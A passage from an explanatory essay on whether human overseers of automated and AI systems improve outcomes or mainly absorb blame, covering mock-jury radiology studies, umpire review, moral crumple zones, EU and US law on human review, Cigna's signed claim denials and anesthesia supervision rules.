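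A follow-up in Nature Health varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read that the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had decided there wasn't one. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 per cent found against the radiologist after one reading and 53 per cent after two. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the counts as 106 of 142 people and 74 of 140. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows yet whether a second reading would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

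In this experiment, both radiologists missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage, so the second reading helped only the radiologist. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer may well still be good practice, since it protects against automation bias. But a hospital that required two readings to reduce its legal risk would pay for extra review and would have to measure separately whether patients benefited.

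### Standard treatment or the AI's advice

An AI that recommends treatment, unlike one that reads scans, may advise something most doctors don't do. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who accepts unusual advice from an AI takes on more legal risk. If they are right, the legally safest way for a doctor to use such a system is to confirm what they would have done anyway.

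Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this argument on potential jurors, using a scenario adapted from the scholars' article. A hospital's AI recommends either the standard 900 milligrams of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual 4,500 for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she comes to harm. The researchers recruited 2,000 American adults, gave each person one of the four versions, and kept the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

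In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received and whether the AI had recommended it.

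| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

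Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", because people gave credit for standard care and for following the AI. In their results, the two effects were additive. The AI's agreement raised ratings by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. A doctor who rejects standard advice therefore earns neither kind of credit and gets the lowest rating, while a doctor who receives unusual advice can earn only one, either by accepting it or by sticking to standard care.

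Price, Gerke and Cohen's argument implies that rejecting unusual advice is safer. The American participants in the 2021 study thought accepting it was slightly safer (5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting), and the three newer samples showed no statistically significant difference. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two choices equivalent, but their test counts any gap under half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points here, as equivalent. That threshold is larger than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice among their American participants, which they treat as a strong incentive. A safer conclusion is that nobody has found a clear penalty for accepting unusual advice.

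The effect of the AI's agreement also fell between the two American samples, from 1.22 to 0.42 points, but the newer study worded its question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. Among the German doctors, the AI's support added 0.24 points for a colleague who gave the standard dose and 0.76 for one who gave the unusual dose. That would mean an AI protects doctors from blame most when they depart from normal practice and most need the protection, although in a sample of 248 the difference could be chance.

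These experiments don't settle the legal question. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides. Also, the patient in the experiments has always been harmed, whereas a doctor deciding whether to follow the advice has to consider how likely harm is. As Tobia and colleagues say, a doctor who is confident that the AI's standard advice will hurt a patient should reject it, even though accepting it would be easier to defend.

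### A radiologist who doubts the AI

Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed and the radiologist thinks the brain is healthy. The radiologist can dismiss the flag or order another test. Let p be the chance that there is a bleed after all, j the chance that a jury would find against the radiologist for missing it, L what the radiologist would lose in that case, and k the trouble to the radiologist of ordering the test. If we assume that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, ordering the test is the safer choice for the radiologist when

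p × j × L > k, or p > k/(jL).

In Bernstein's experiment, j rose from about 0.56 without an AI to about 0.75 when the AI had found the bleed. If L and k stay the same, the radiologist should order the test at a value of p about a quarter lower than before. The radiologist would order more tests even if the AI's flag carried no information.

This formula leaves out the patient's interests. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety, discomfort and further tests as a result. Doctors call such choices defensive medicine, meaning care they give or avoid mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some defensive tests do find disease. If missing a bleed is disastrous and a scan is cheap, patients may be better off when radiologists test at a lower level of suspicion.

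The incentive reverses when the AI finds nothing and the radiologist is suspicious. Jurors are somewhat easier on a radiologist if the AI made the same mistake, especially if they know that the AI often misses things, so the radiologist has less reason to keep looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, found that doctors' accuracy fell sharply in some studies when the AI gave wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Automation bias would produce the same result, so this isn't evidence that the doctors were responding to blame.

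Mock jury studies can show what doctors have reason to fear, but not how doctors respond to that fear. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also says that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, which would make it easy to prove later that a radiologist had disagreed with the AI. *Health Transformation Project and Defensive Medicine Practice among Neurosurgeons in Turkey* reports that 68 per cent of the surgeons it surveyed saw every patient as a potential lawsuit. Neither survey tested whether this fear changed how doctors treated patients.

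Chan, Gentzkow and Yu came closer to measuring behavior in a 2022 study of radiologists looking for pneumonia. The study found that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose it in healthy patients because they considered a missed case the worse mistake. A radiologist who can't tell sick patients from healthy ones has more need for a rule about which way to err. But the study examined radiologists' own readings, not their response to an AI, and they may fear missing pneumonia for the patient's sake rather than because they could be blamed.

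Court records don't yet supply the missing evidence. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there weren't enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. According to Penn State, most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest can take years to get through court.

### Umpires under electronic review

Tennis offers direct evidence about professionals at work, though here the machine checks the human. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge an official's call. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed on the stadium screen where the ball had landed, and wrong calls were publicly overturned. Hawk-Eye recorded the bounces whether or not anyone challenged, so researchers can also count unchallenged mistakes, which is impossible with bail.

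A wrong "out" call can cause officials more trouble than a wrong "in" call, because it is harder to put right. If an official calls a ball "in" and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger normally wins the point and the matter is closed. A wrong "out" call interrupts the rally, so the chair umpire has to rule on whether the challenger gets the point or the players replay it, and that ruling can set off another argument.

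In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) compared 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. When balls landed within 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent, once players could challenge. For balls the same distance inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Officials had shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which cause less trouble when corrected.

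Among balls within 100 millimetres of the line, challenges corrected about 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls but only 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls. After a public reversal during a match, officials became less likely to repeat that type of mistake. They changed more after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call, so they were not simply avoiding the mistake they were most likely to be caught making.

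The tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When Almog and colleagues restricted the comparison to events they could observe before and after the change, their combined measure of the shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also can't say how much of the shift came from embarrassment, learning or a wish to avoid arguments, though a senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

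*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, reported that officials made fewer mistakes overall under review. In the revised version, the change in overall accuracy within 100 millimetres of the line is not statistically significant, but the error rate rose by 7.3 points on the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 millimetres.

Since 2026, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls, and 54 per cent of the 8,447 challenges up to late August succeeded. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that umpires adjusted their calls near the same edge of the strike zone after a public reversal, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. If overseers respond to blame in the same way, a single embarrassing correction may have little lasting effect.

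A principal who looks only at overall accuracy can miss a shift in the type of mistake. For every 100 tennis calls near the line, wrong "in" calls rose from 5.61 to 6.19 under review, while wrong "out" calls fell from 8.28 to 6.27. This is an improvement if both mistakes are equally bad. But Almog and colleagues calculate that if an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected "out" mistake, and correcting calls has no downside, the review system is less valuable than it would have been if officials had not changed their behaviour.

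## Why do organisations want a human signature on automated decisions?

The organisations that employ overseers also worry about blame. When an automated system harms someone, a named person who approved the decision or was supposed to be watching may draw some of the blame away from the company or agency. Having that person in place can also exempt the system from regulation or make its decisions harder to challenge in court. The organisation can benefit in these ways even if the person could not have prevented the harm.

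### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. It can arise without anyone planning it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor, which shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge for the water level and inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They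 concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account leaves out the managers and designers. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The designers had given the operators too little information.

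Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft's computers stopped protecting it against a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. The nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings and silenced the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on its planes, but had not yet replaced them on this one.

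The rules for certifying autopilots made it likely that the pilots would take the blame. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A separate regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. So if an autopilot hands over control as designed and the crew then crashes, only the crew has failed under these rules.

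Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and reporters and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its maker. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the public heard about the accidents. She expects operators to take the blame when an accident makes news at once and they knew, at least in part, that the system was failing but were poorly placed to correct it.

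Elish's evidence comes mostly from press coverage and official reports, and she does not study legal liability. She shows that blame tends to fall on operators, but not that employers put them there to take it. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver was looking down, and police concluded that she had been streaming a television show.

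Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The company soon settled with the victim's family. In 2019, prosecutors said they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber also faced consequences, halting its road tests for about nine months and selling the self-driving unit in 2020.

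The driver may have had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" implies, since she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* attributes her behaviour to the "vigilance decrement", the decline in people's ability to notice problems when they passively monitor a system that usually works. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

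An overseer who charges a fee for each check gains from being consulted, and the principal pays. In Tempe, the company benefited from having someone in the seat, while that person earned a wage and was later convicted. People who understood that risk would ask for more pay or refuse the job, so an employer gets this protection from blame most cheaply by hiring people who don't foresee the legal risk.

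The protection is limited because employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff cause through carelessness at work, and Uber settled with the family. The driver's presence was more useful against criminal charges and bad publicity. A company that sells its system to the public can shift more of the cost, because the person at the controls is a customer. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars should change lanes by themselves only after the driver had clicked the turn signal. The click, which Elish describes as a form of sign-off, would make the manoeuvre the driver's decision.

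Negligence law should in principle protect people from blame for errors they had no reasonable way to catch. American courts often use a formula associated with the judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that satisfies

B < P × L.

Under the Hand formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). If a $50 check would prevent a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $100, so skipping the check is negligent. Htin argues that if a hospital uses an AI because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, B is effectively infinite for a doctor who has to verify the result. That makes the formula useless or, as some others argue, means that the doctor is not negligent. Htin worries that judges and juries will reason backwards from the injury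 and assume that somebody must have failed to take a precaution. Social workers who use risk scores face a similar problem. If they override the score and a child dies, people will say they ignored the data, and if they follow a biased score, people will blame them for the bias.

### Whom people blame

A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two online experiments. Participants read about a hospital AI that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They then rated how responsible the AI was, along with the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

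The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three arrangements: the AI needed the nurse's authorisation to act, it acted alone but the nurse could intervene, or it ran without any human control. Ratings of the nurse in the third arrangement differed from those in the other two by more than 1.39 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. Whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or merely had the power to intervene made almost no difference to anyone's rating.

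The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the good version, the AI responded to what the people in charge thought important, and at least one person understood what it could and could not do. When the hospital had not met these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but did not hold the nurse who operated the system any less responsible, as Elish's theory would predict.

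The effect on the designers and the board was fairly small, explaining roughly 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. Both experiments also describe only one kind of accident, and ratings in an online survey are very different from a verdict. Still, the results suggest that an employer who wants someone to share the blame need not give that person a say in every decision. A nurse with an override button would attract about as much blame as one who approves each case, and her oversight would take up less of the hospital's time.

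### When the law rewards a human's presence

*Humans in the Loop* describes several ways American law encourages organisations to keep a person involved. Medical software normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which takes time and money. A 2016 law exempts some software that only advises a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff about a dangerous reaction to infection, its team worked with regulators to ensure it qualified as advice, not as a diagnostic device. The exemption depends on how the maker intends people to use the software, and nobody has to show that doctors actually review its reasoning.

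Having a person in the process can also protect a decision from legal challenge. American courts have struck down several automated government decisions because the procedure was unfair, including those of a system that automatically disqualified people from food assistance. It is harder to argue that a procedure was unfair if an official took part. Makers who leave the human out may also have to accept more liability. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor, carries malpractice insurance for it.

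These advantages can outweigh the effect on safety. Suppose a company's system has a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost the company $2 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A monitor who never prevents an accident costs $60,000 a year. If the monitor's presence exempts the company from $50,000 a year in regulatory costs and would deflect a fifth of the cost of an accident, which is worth another $20,000 a year on average, the monitor is worth $70,000 a year. A monitor who halves the risk of an accident but brings no legal advantage is worth only $50,000, so at the same wage the company would do better to hire the one who prevents nothing. These figures are invented, but the same choice arises whenever a company gains more from the legal effect of a monitor's presence than from the accidents a monitor would prevent.

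### "Solely" automated

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but they must then usually offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Read literally, the word "solely" lets an organisation avoid these duties by adding a person who clicks "approve".

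European data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018 guidance. They said that human involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Even so, legal scholars have disagreed about whether nominal involvement might be enough under the text itself.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it kept the weighting secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would be left without an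 explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender would not know how the score was produced.

After this ruling, Article 22 can cover the score even if a bank employee signs the final decision, depending on how much the score influences the result. The Court did not say how much influence is too much. To prove that the score had too much influence, an applicant needs evidence about how the lender treats other people with similar scores. Lenders can respond by letting staff depart from the score more often, or by keeping records that make it look as if staff do.

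### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by regulating the overseer's abilities. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must choose qualified overseers and give them "the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). *Humans in the Loop* criticised the Act's 2021 draft for mentioning competence, training and authority only in its preamble.

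These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delays them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. The Act will cover systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that installs a system in 2027 and leaves its design alone may therefore never have to give it a competent overseer under the Act.

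For most systems, the Act requires that someone be able to step in, but not that anyone examine each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. A second signature helps only if the second person checks the match independently, and they have less reason to do so if they know a colleague has already confirmed it.

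In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, but that the systems penalise that person. She also mentions contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models, several of whom lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, according to 404 Media. A company can appoint a competent, trained and authorised overseer and still end up with AI checking AI output.

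### What a doctor's signature did for Cigna

A required review can become a formality. Cigna's medical directors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. An algorithm had already identified the claims to refuse, and the company needed a doctor's name on each one only because many states require a doctor's review. With that signature, the program's output could pass as a medical judgement.

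A former Cigna executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that people at the company had wondered whether such quick refusals met the legal requirement, and that Cigna's lawyers approved the idea. By this account, the company designed the process around the least review its lawyers thought the law would accept, so it did not depend on the doctors being lazy or badly trained.

Cigna called the report biased and said that the system merely matched codes and did not use AI. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care. That does not help a patient who then has to pay the bill. But if the task is only to match codes, as when a claim lists a test that the policy never covers for that diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to add, and a clerk could refuse the claim just as accurately. Lawmakers could allow insurers to refuse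 such claims without a doctor, provided they tell patients so. A doctor's signature implies that someone with medical training considered the case. The details of a case sometimes mattered, as they did for the patient who successfully appealed over a vitamin D test. The class action may decide whether Cigna had to do more for its members than have a doctor sign the refusals.

California has since passed Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and forbids health insurers to let an algorithm deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It is hard to see how anyone could do that in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator enforcing it has to check logs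 of what reviewers opened and for how long. The law also leaves out many people, because state insurance law mostly does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, targets batch signing more directly. A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely "solely" on anyone else's recommendation. The last condition has the same weakness as Article 22 of the GDPR, since a director who glances at one other line in the file can claim to have relied on something else. Both states require a review and not just a signature, but neither pays or protects the doctor who carries it out. The insurer still employs that doctor and can measure their speed.

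### Does requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely. Green argues that because overseers often miss an algorithm's errors, these rules falsely reassure the public about systems that governments should have fixed or rejected.

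One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether sentencing judges could use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but allowed the program as long as judges used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score does not affect sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's concerns about its quality remain.

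Oversight rules also allow officials to praise an algorithm for outperforming people and then defend it by saying people have the last word. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies that supplied it blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" detective work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, since they had chosen to use the system.

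The city still paid the man $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and agreed to restrict how police use facial recognition. Green's examples show officials and vendors trying to shift blame, but not how often they succeed. Nor has anyone measured how many governments would have rejected an algorithm if they had been unable to promise human oversight. Green also acknowledges exceptions to his evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

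Green wants agencies to justify each system publicly and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works before they may use the system. A signature that improves nothing would then no longer help an organisation get approval. He does not conclude that algorithms should run without people.

### What a person can offer besides accuracy

Human overseers may be useful even if they rarely catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* argues that lawmakers often have purposes other than catching errors in mind and should say which ones. A person may be there to take over in an emergency or to help people who cannot use the system themselves. Regulators might require human approval of financial trades because people are slow, and the delay would limit the damage from high-speed trading.

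Dignity is the hardest of these purposes to assess. Some lawyers believe that letting a machine make a serious decision about a person is degrading, because it reduces them to their data. The strongest version of this view holds that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. A weaker version holds that people need a chance to explain themselves to someone who can take their circumstances into account. This version is easier to apply, because we can check whether the overseer listens and has the power to change the result. Even the strong version gives little support to signing refusals in batches, because it is hard for an overseer to show respect for people they know nothing about.

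Human involvement may also make people more willing to accept a decision. *Humans in the Loop* cites research by Martin and Waldman, who found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The source of the data mattered far more to them, though. There is a danger in using a person to make decisions more acceptable, because someone who only reads out a program's conclusion can have this effect without having influenced the conclusion.

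Accountability requires someone who can answer for a decision. Crootof and her co-authors think it can be fair to hold the overseer responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Without these, the overseer is what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes blame that belongs elsewhere. An organisation can also provide accountability without a signature on every decision, for example by naming the executive who chose the system and making that person answer for its error rate.

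A person who hears appeals could also serve several of these purposes, and would cost far less than one who approves every case. Someone who has lost a benefit or a loan could then talk to an official who has time to read the file. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or can't wait for the answer.

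## Does paid medical supervision improve care?

American doctors have long been paid to supervise nurses who could do much of the same work alone. States have different supervision rules and have changed them at different times, so researchers can compare how patients fare with more supervision and with less. There is no similar record for machines that treat patients on their own, because hospitals have used so few of them. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling one, the Sedasys sedation machine, in 2016.

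A doctor who supervises four nurses has a job much like supervising four AI agents. Both supervisors divide their attention among workers who rarely make mistakes, and both can collect the same pay whether or not they catch one. But nurses can lose their licences or be sued, and they can usually tell when a case is beyond their ability and call for help. An AI agent faces neither penalty and may not notice when it needs help. So an overseer who adds little to a good nurse's work might still add a lot to an AI agent's. Copies of one AI agent are also more likely than nurses to make the same mistake at the same time.

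Doctors and nurses also compete for this work, and members of the two professions wrote or paid for much of the research on it.

### Half a fee for each operation

A nurse anesthetist or another trained person stays with the patient throughout an operation. An anesthesiologist, a doctor who specialises in anesthesia, may direct several of these people in different rooms. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, calls this "medical direction". It pays half the usual anesthesia fee for the doctor and half for the nurse, while either would bring in the whole fee by working alone. Medical direction covers at most four operations at once, and Medicare pays the doctor much less beyond that.

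To collect the half fee, the anesthesiologist must do and record seven things for each patient: examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the anesthesia plan, personally take part in its most demanding stages, make sure a qualified person does the rest, check on the patient frequently, stay physically available for emergencies, and provide any care needed afterwards. The demanding stages include induction, when the patient loses consciousness, and emergence, when the patient wakes up. According to *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012), many hospitals don't tell their staff who insures a patient, so they follow Medicare's rules for everyone.

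If all cases pay alike, an anesthesiologist who directs two operations at half the fee each brings in as much as one who works alone, and one who directs four brings in twice as much. A group that covers twelve operating rooms earns twelve half fees for direction however it divides the work, but it needs six doctors if each covers two rooms and only three if each covers four. Epstein and Dexter note that many groups see an incentive to have each doctor cover more rooms.

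### When states dropped the requirement

A separate Medicare rule required a doctor to supervise every nurse anesthetist. That doctor could be the surgeon, who got no extra fee for it and usually left the anesthesia to the nurse. In 1997 the agency that runs Medicare proposed leaving the matter to the states, because it had found no good evidence for the requirement. Anesthesiologists objected, and the final rule of November 2001 kept the requirement but let governors exempt their states by sending a letter. Fourteen governors had done so by 2005.

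In *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) used Medicare bills from 1999 to 2005 to analyse 481,440 hospital stays for surgery, of which 68,744 were in states that opted out at some point. They counted deaths in hospital and seven kinds of complication, and adjusted for age, sex, race, year and the difficulty of the procedure. The table shows the odds of each outcome in the opt-out states relative to the odds for patients whose anesthesiologist worked alone in a state that kept the rule. A figure below 1 means lower odds in the opt-out states.

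| Who gave the anesthesia | Death, before opt-out | Death, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse without an anesthesiologist | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.798 | 0.813 |
| Anesthesiologist alone | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Both together | 0.708 | 0.565 | 0.927 | 0.903 |

None of the changes in deaths was statistically significant. Dulisse and Cromwell concluded that opting out of the requirement had not harmed patients and recommended that Medicare drop it everywhere.

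However, opting out hardly changed who gave the anesthesia. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations in which nurses worked without an anesthesiologist rose by about five points in both groups of states, from 17.6 to 22.5 per cent in the opt-out states and from 7 to 12 per cent in the others. A governor's letter removed only Medicare's requirement for a supervisor, and hospitals could still require one.

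These data also make it hard to compare nurses with anesthesiologists. Anesthesiologists working alone took on harder procedures, about one point higher on Medicare's scale for pricing anesthesia, and each point was associated with a 7 per cent higher risk of death. Dulisse and Cromwell adjusted for this, but the bills didn't include the usual score for how ill a patient is before surgery. The rule also can't explain why the opt-out states did better, because they already had fewer deaths and complications before they opted out.

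Comparing nurses who worked without an anesthesiologist before and after the opt-out avoids most of these problems. The main change for them was that Medicare no longer required a surgeon to take responsibility for their work, and their patients did about as well as before. But the sample has only about 27,000 hospital stays after the opt-outs, and nurses worked without an anesthesiologist in fewer than a quarter of them. At a death rate of roughly 2 per cent, that would be about 120 deaths, too few to rule out a one-fifth increase in mortality. Most of those patients will also have died of something other than the anesthesia, so even a large rise in anesthetic deaths could have gone unnoticed.

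The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for the study, and its members stood to gain from the recommendation, which is a reason to want a second study from someone without a stake. The government promised one in 2001, but the association, now called the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology, says in its *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026) that to its knowledge nobody has started it. By July 2026, 27 states and Guam had opted out, some of them only for small or rural hospitals.

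So the opt-outs give some evidence that a surgeon's nominal supervision did little for patients. Dulisse and Cromwell add that ending it would free surgeons from legal responsibility for other people's anesthesia, a responsibility that made them something like a moral crumple zone. The study provides much less evidence about anesthesiologists who actually direct the nurse.

### Two patients at the same moment

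An anesthesiologist can't attend two inductions at once. To find out how often that would be necessary, Epstein and Dexter took a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They marked the minutes when each patient needed an anesthesiologist present, such as during induction, emergence, turning an unconscious patient over, or prolonged, dangerously low blood pressure. Then they calculated whether different staffing levels would have provided enough anesthesiologists, counting any shortage of at least five minutes as a lapse.

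Supervision would have lapsed at least once on 35 per cent of days with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99 per cent of days with one for every three. The morning rush was the main cause. If 24 rooms share eight anesthesiologists and nine patients need one at 7:30, at least one patient has to wait or go without. After 8 a.m., one anesthesiologist for every three rooms would have been too few on only 14 per cent of days, or 62 per cent once staff breaks were included.

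Other anesthesiologists objected in print that "lapse" was the wrong word. Epstein and Dexter had calculated what would happen if every room kept to its schedule, rather than observing what doctors did. In practice, the critics said, anesthesiologists decide which patient to start first and the other waits a few minutes, which may annoy the surgeon but harms nobody. They also thought the definition of induction was too broad, because it began when the patient entered the room and so included moving the patient and attaching monitors.

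The critics are right that these figures don't show that anyone was absent. Dangerous vital signs made up less than 15 per cent of the minutes that counted as critical, and most of the rest were planned steps that could wait. A single lapse in any of the 24 rooms counted against the whole day, so the lapses on 35 per cent of days involved a far smaller share of patients. But Epstein and Dexter were cautious in other ways. They ignored several kinds of alarm and assumed that any free anesthesiologist could step into any room.

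The study does show that the schedule and the signed record can't both be accurate. A hospital that gives each anesthesiologist three rooms and starts them all at once must either delay some operations, by an average of about 22 minutes, or let some patients be put under anesthesia without the doctor present. Medicare pays for direction of up to four rooms, which is more than a doctor can cover on a busy morning while completing every step Medicare requires. The hospital's managers can see a late start, but they can detect a missing anesthesiologist only if someone compares the times in the records. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought the doctor didn't need to be in the room for a simple case with an experienced nurse. They may be right about the patient's safety, but Medicare still requires the doctor to record having been there.

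### What happens as one doctor covers more rooms

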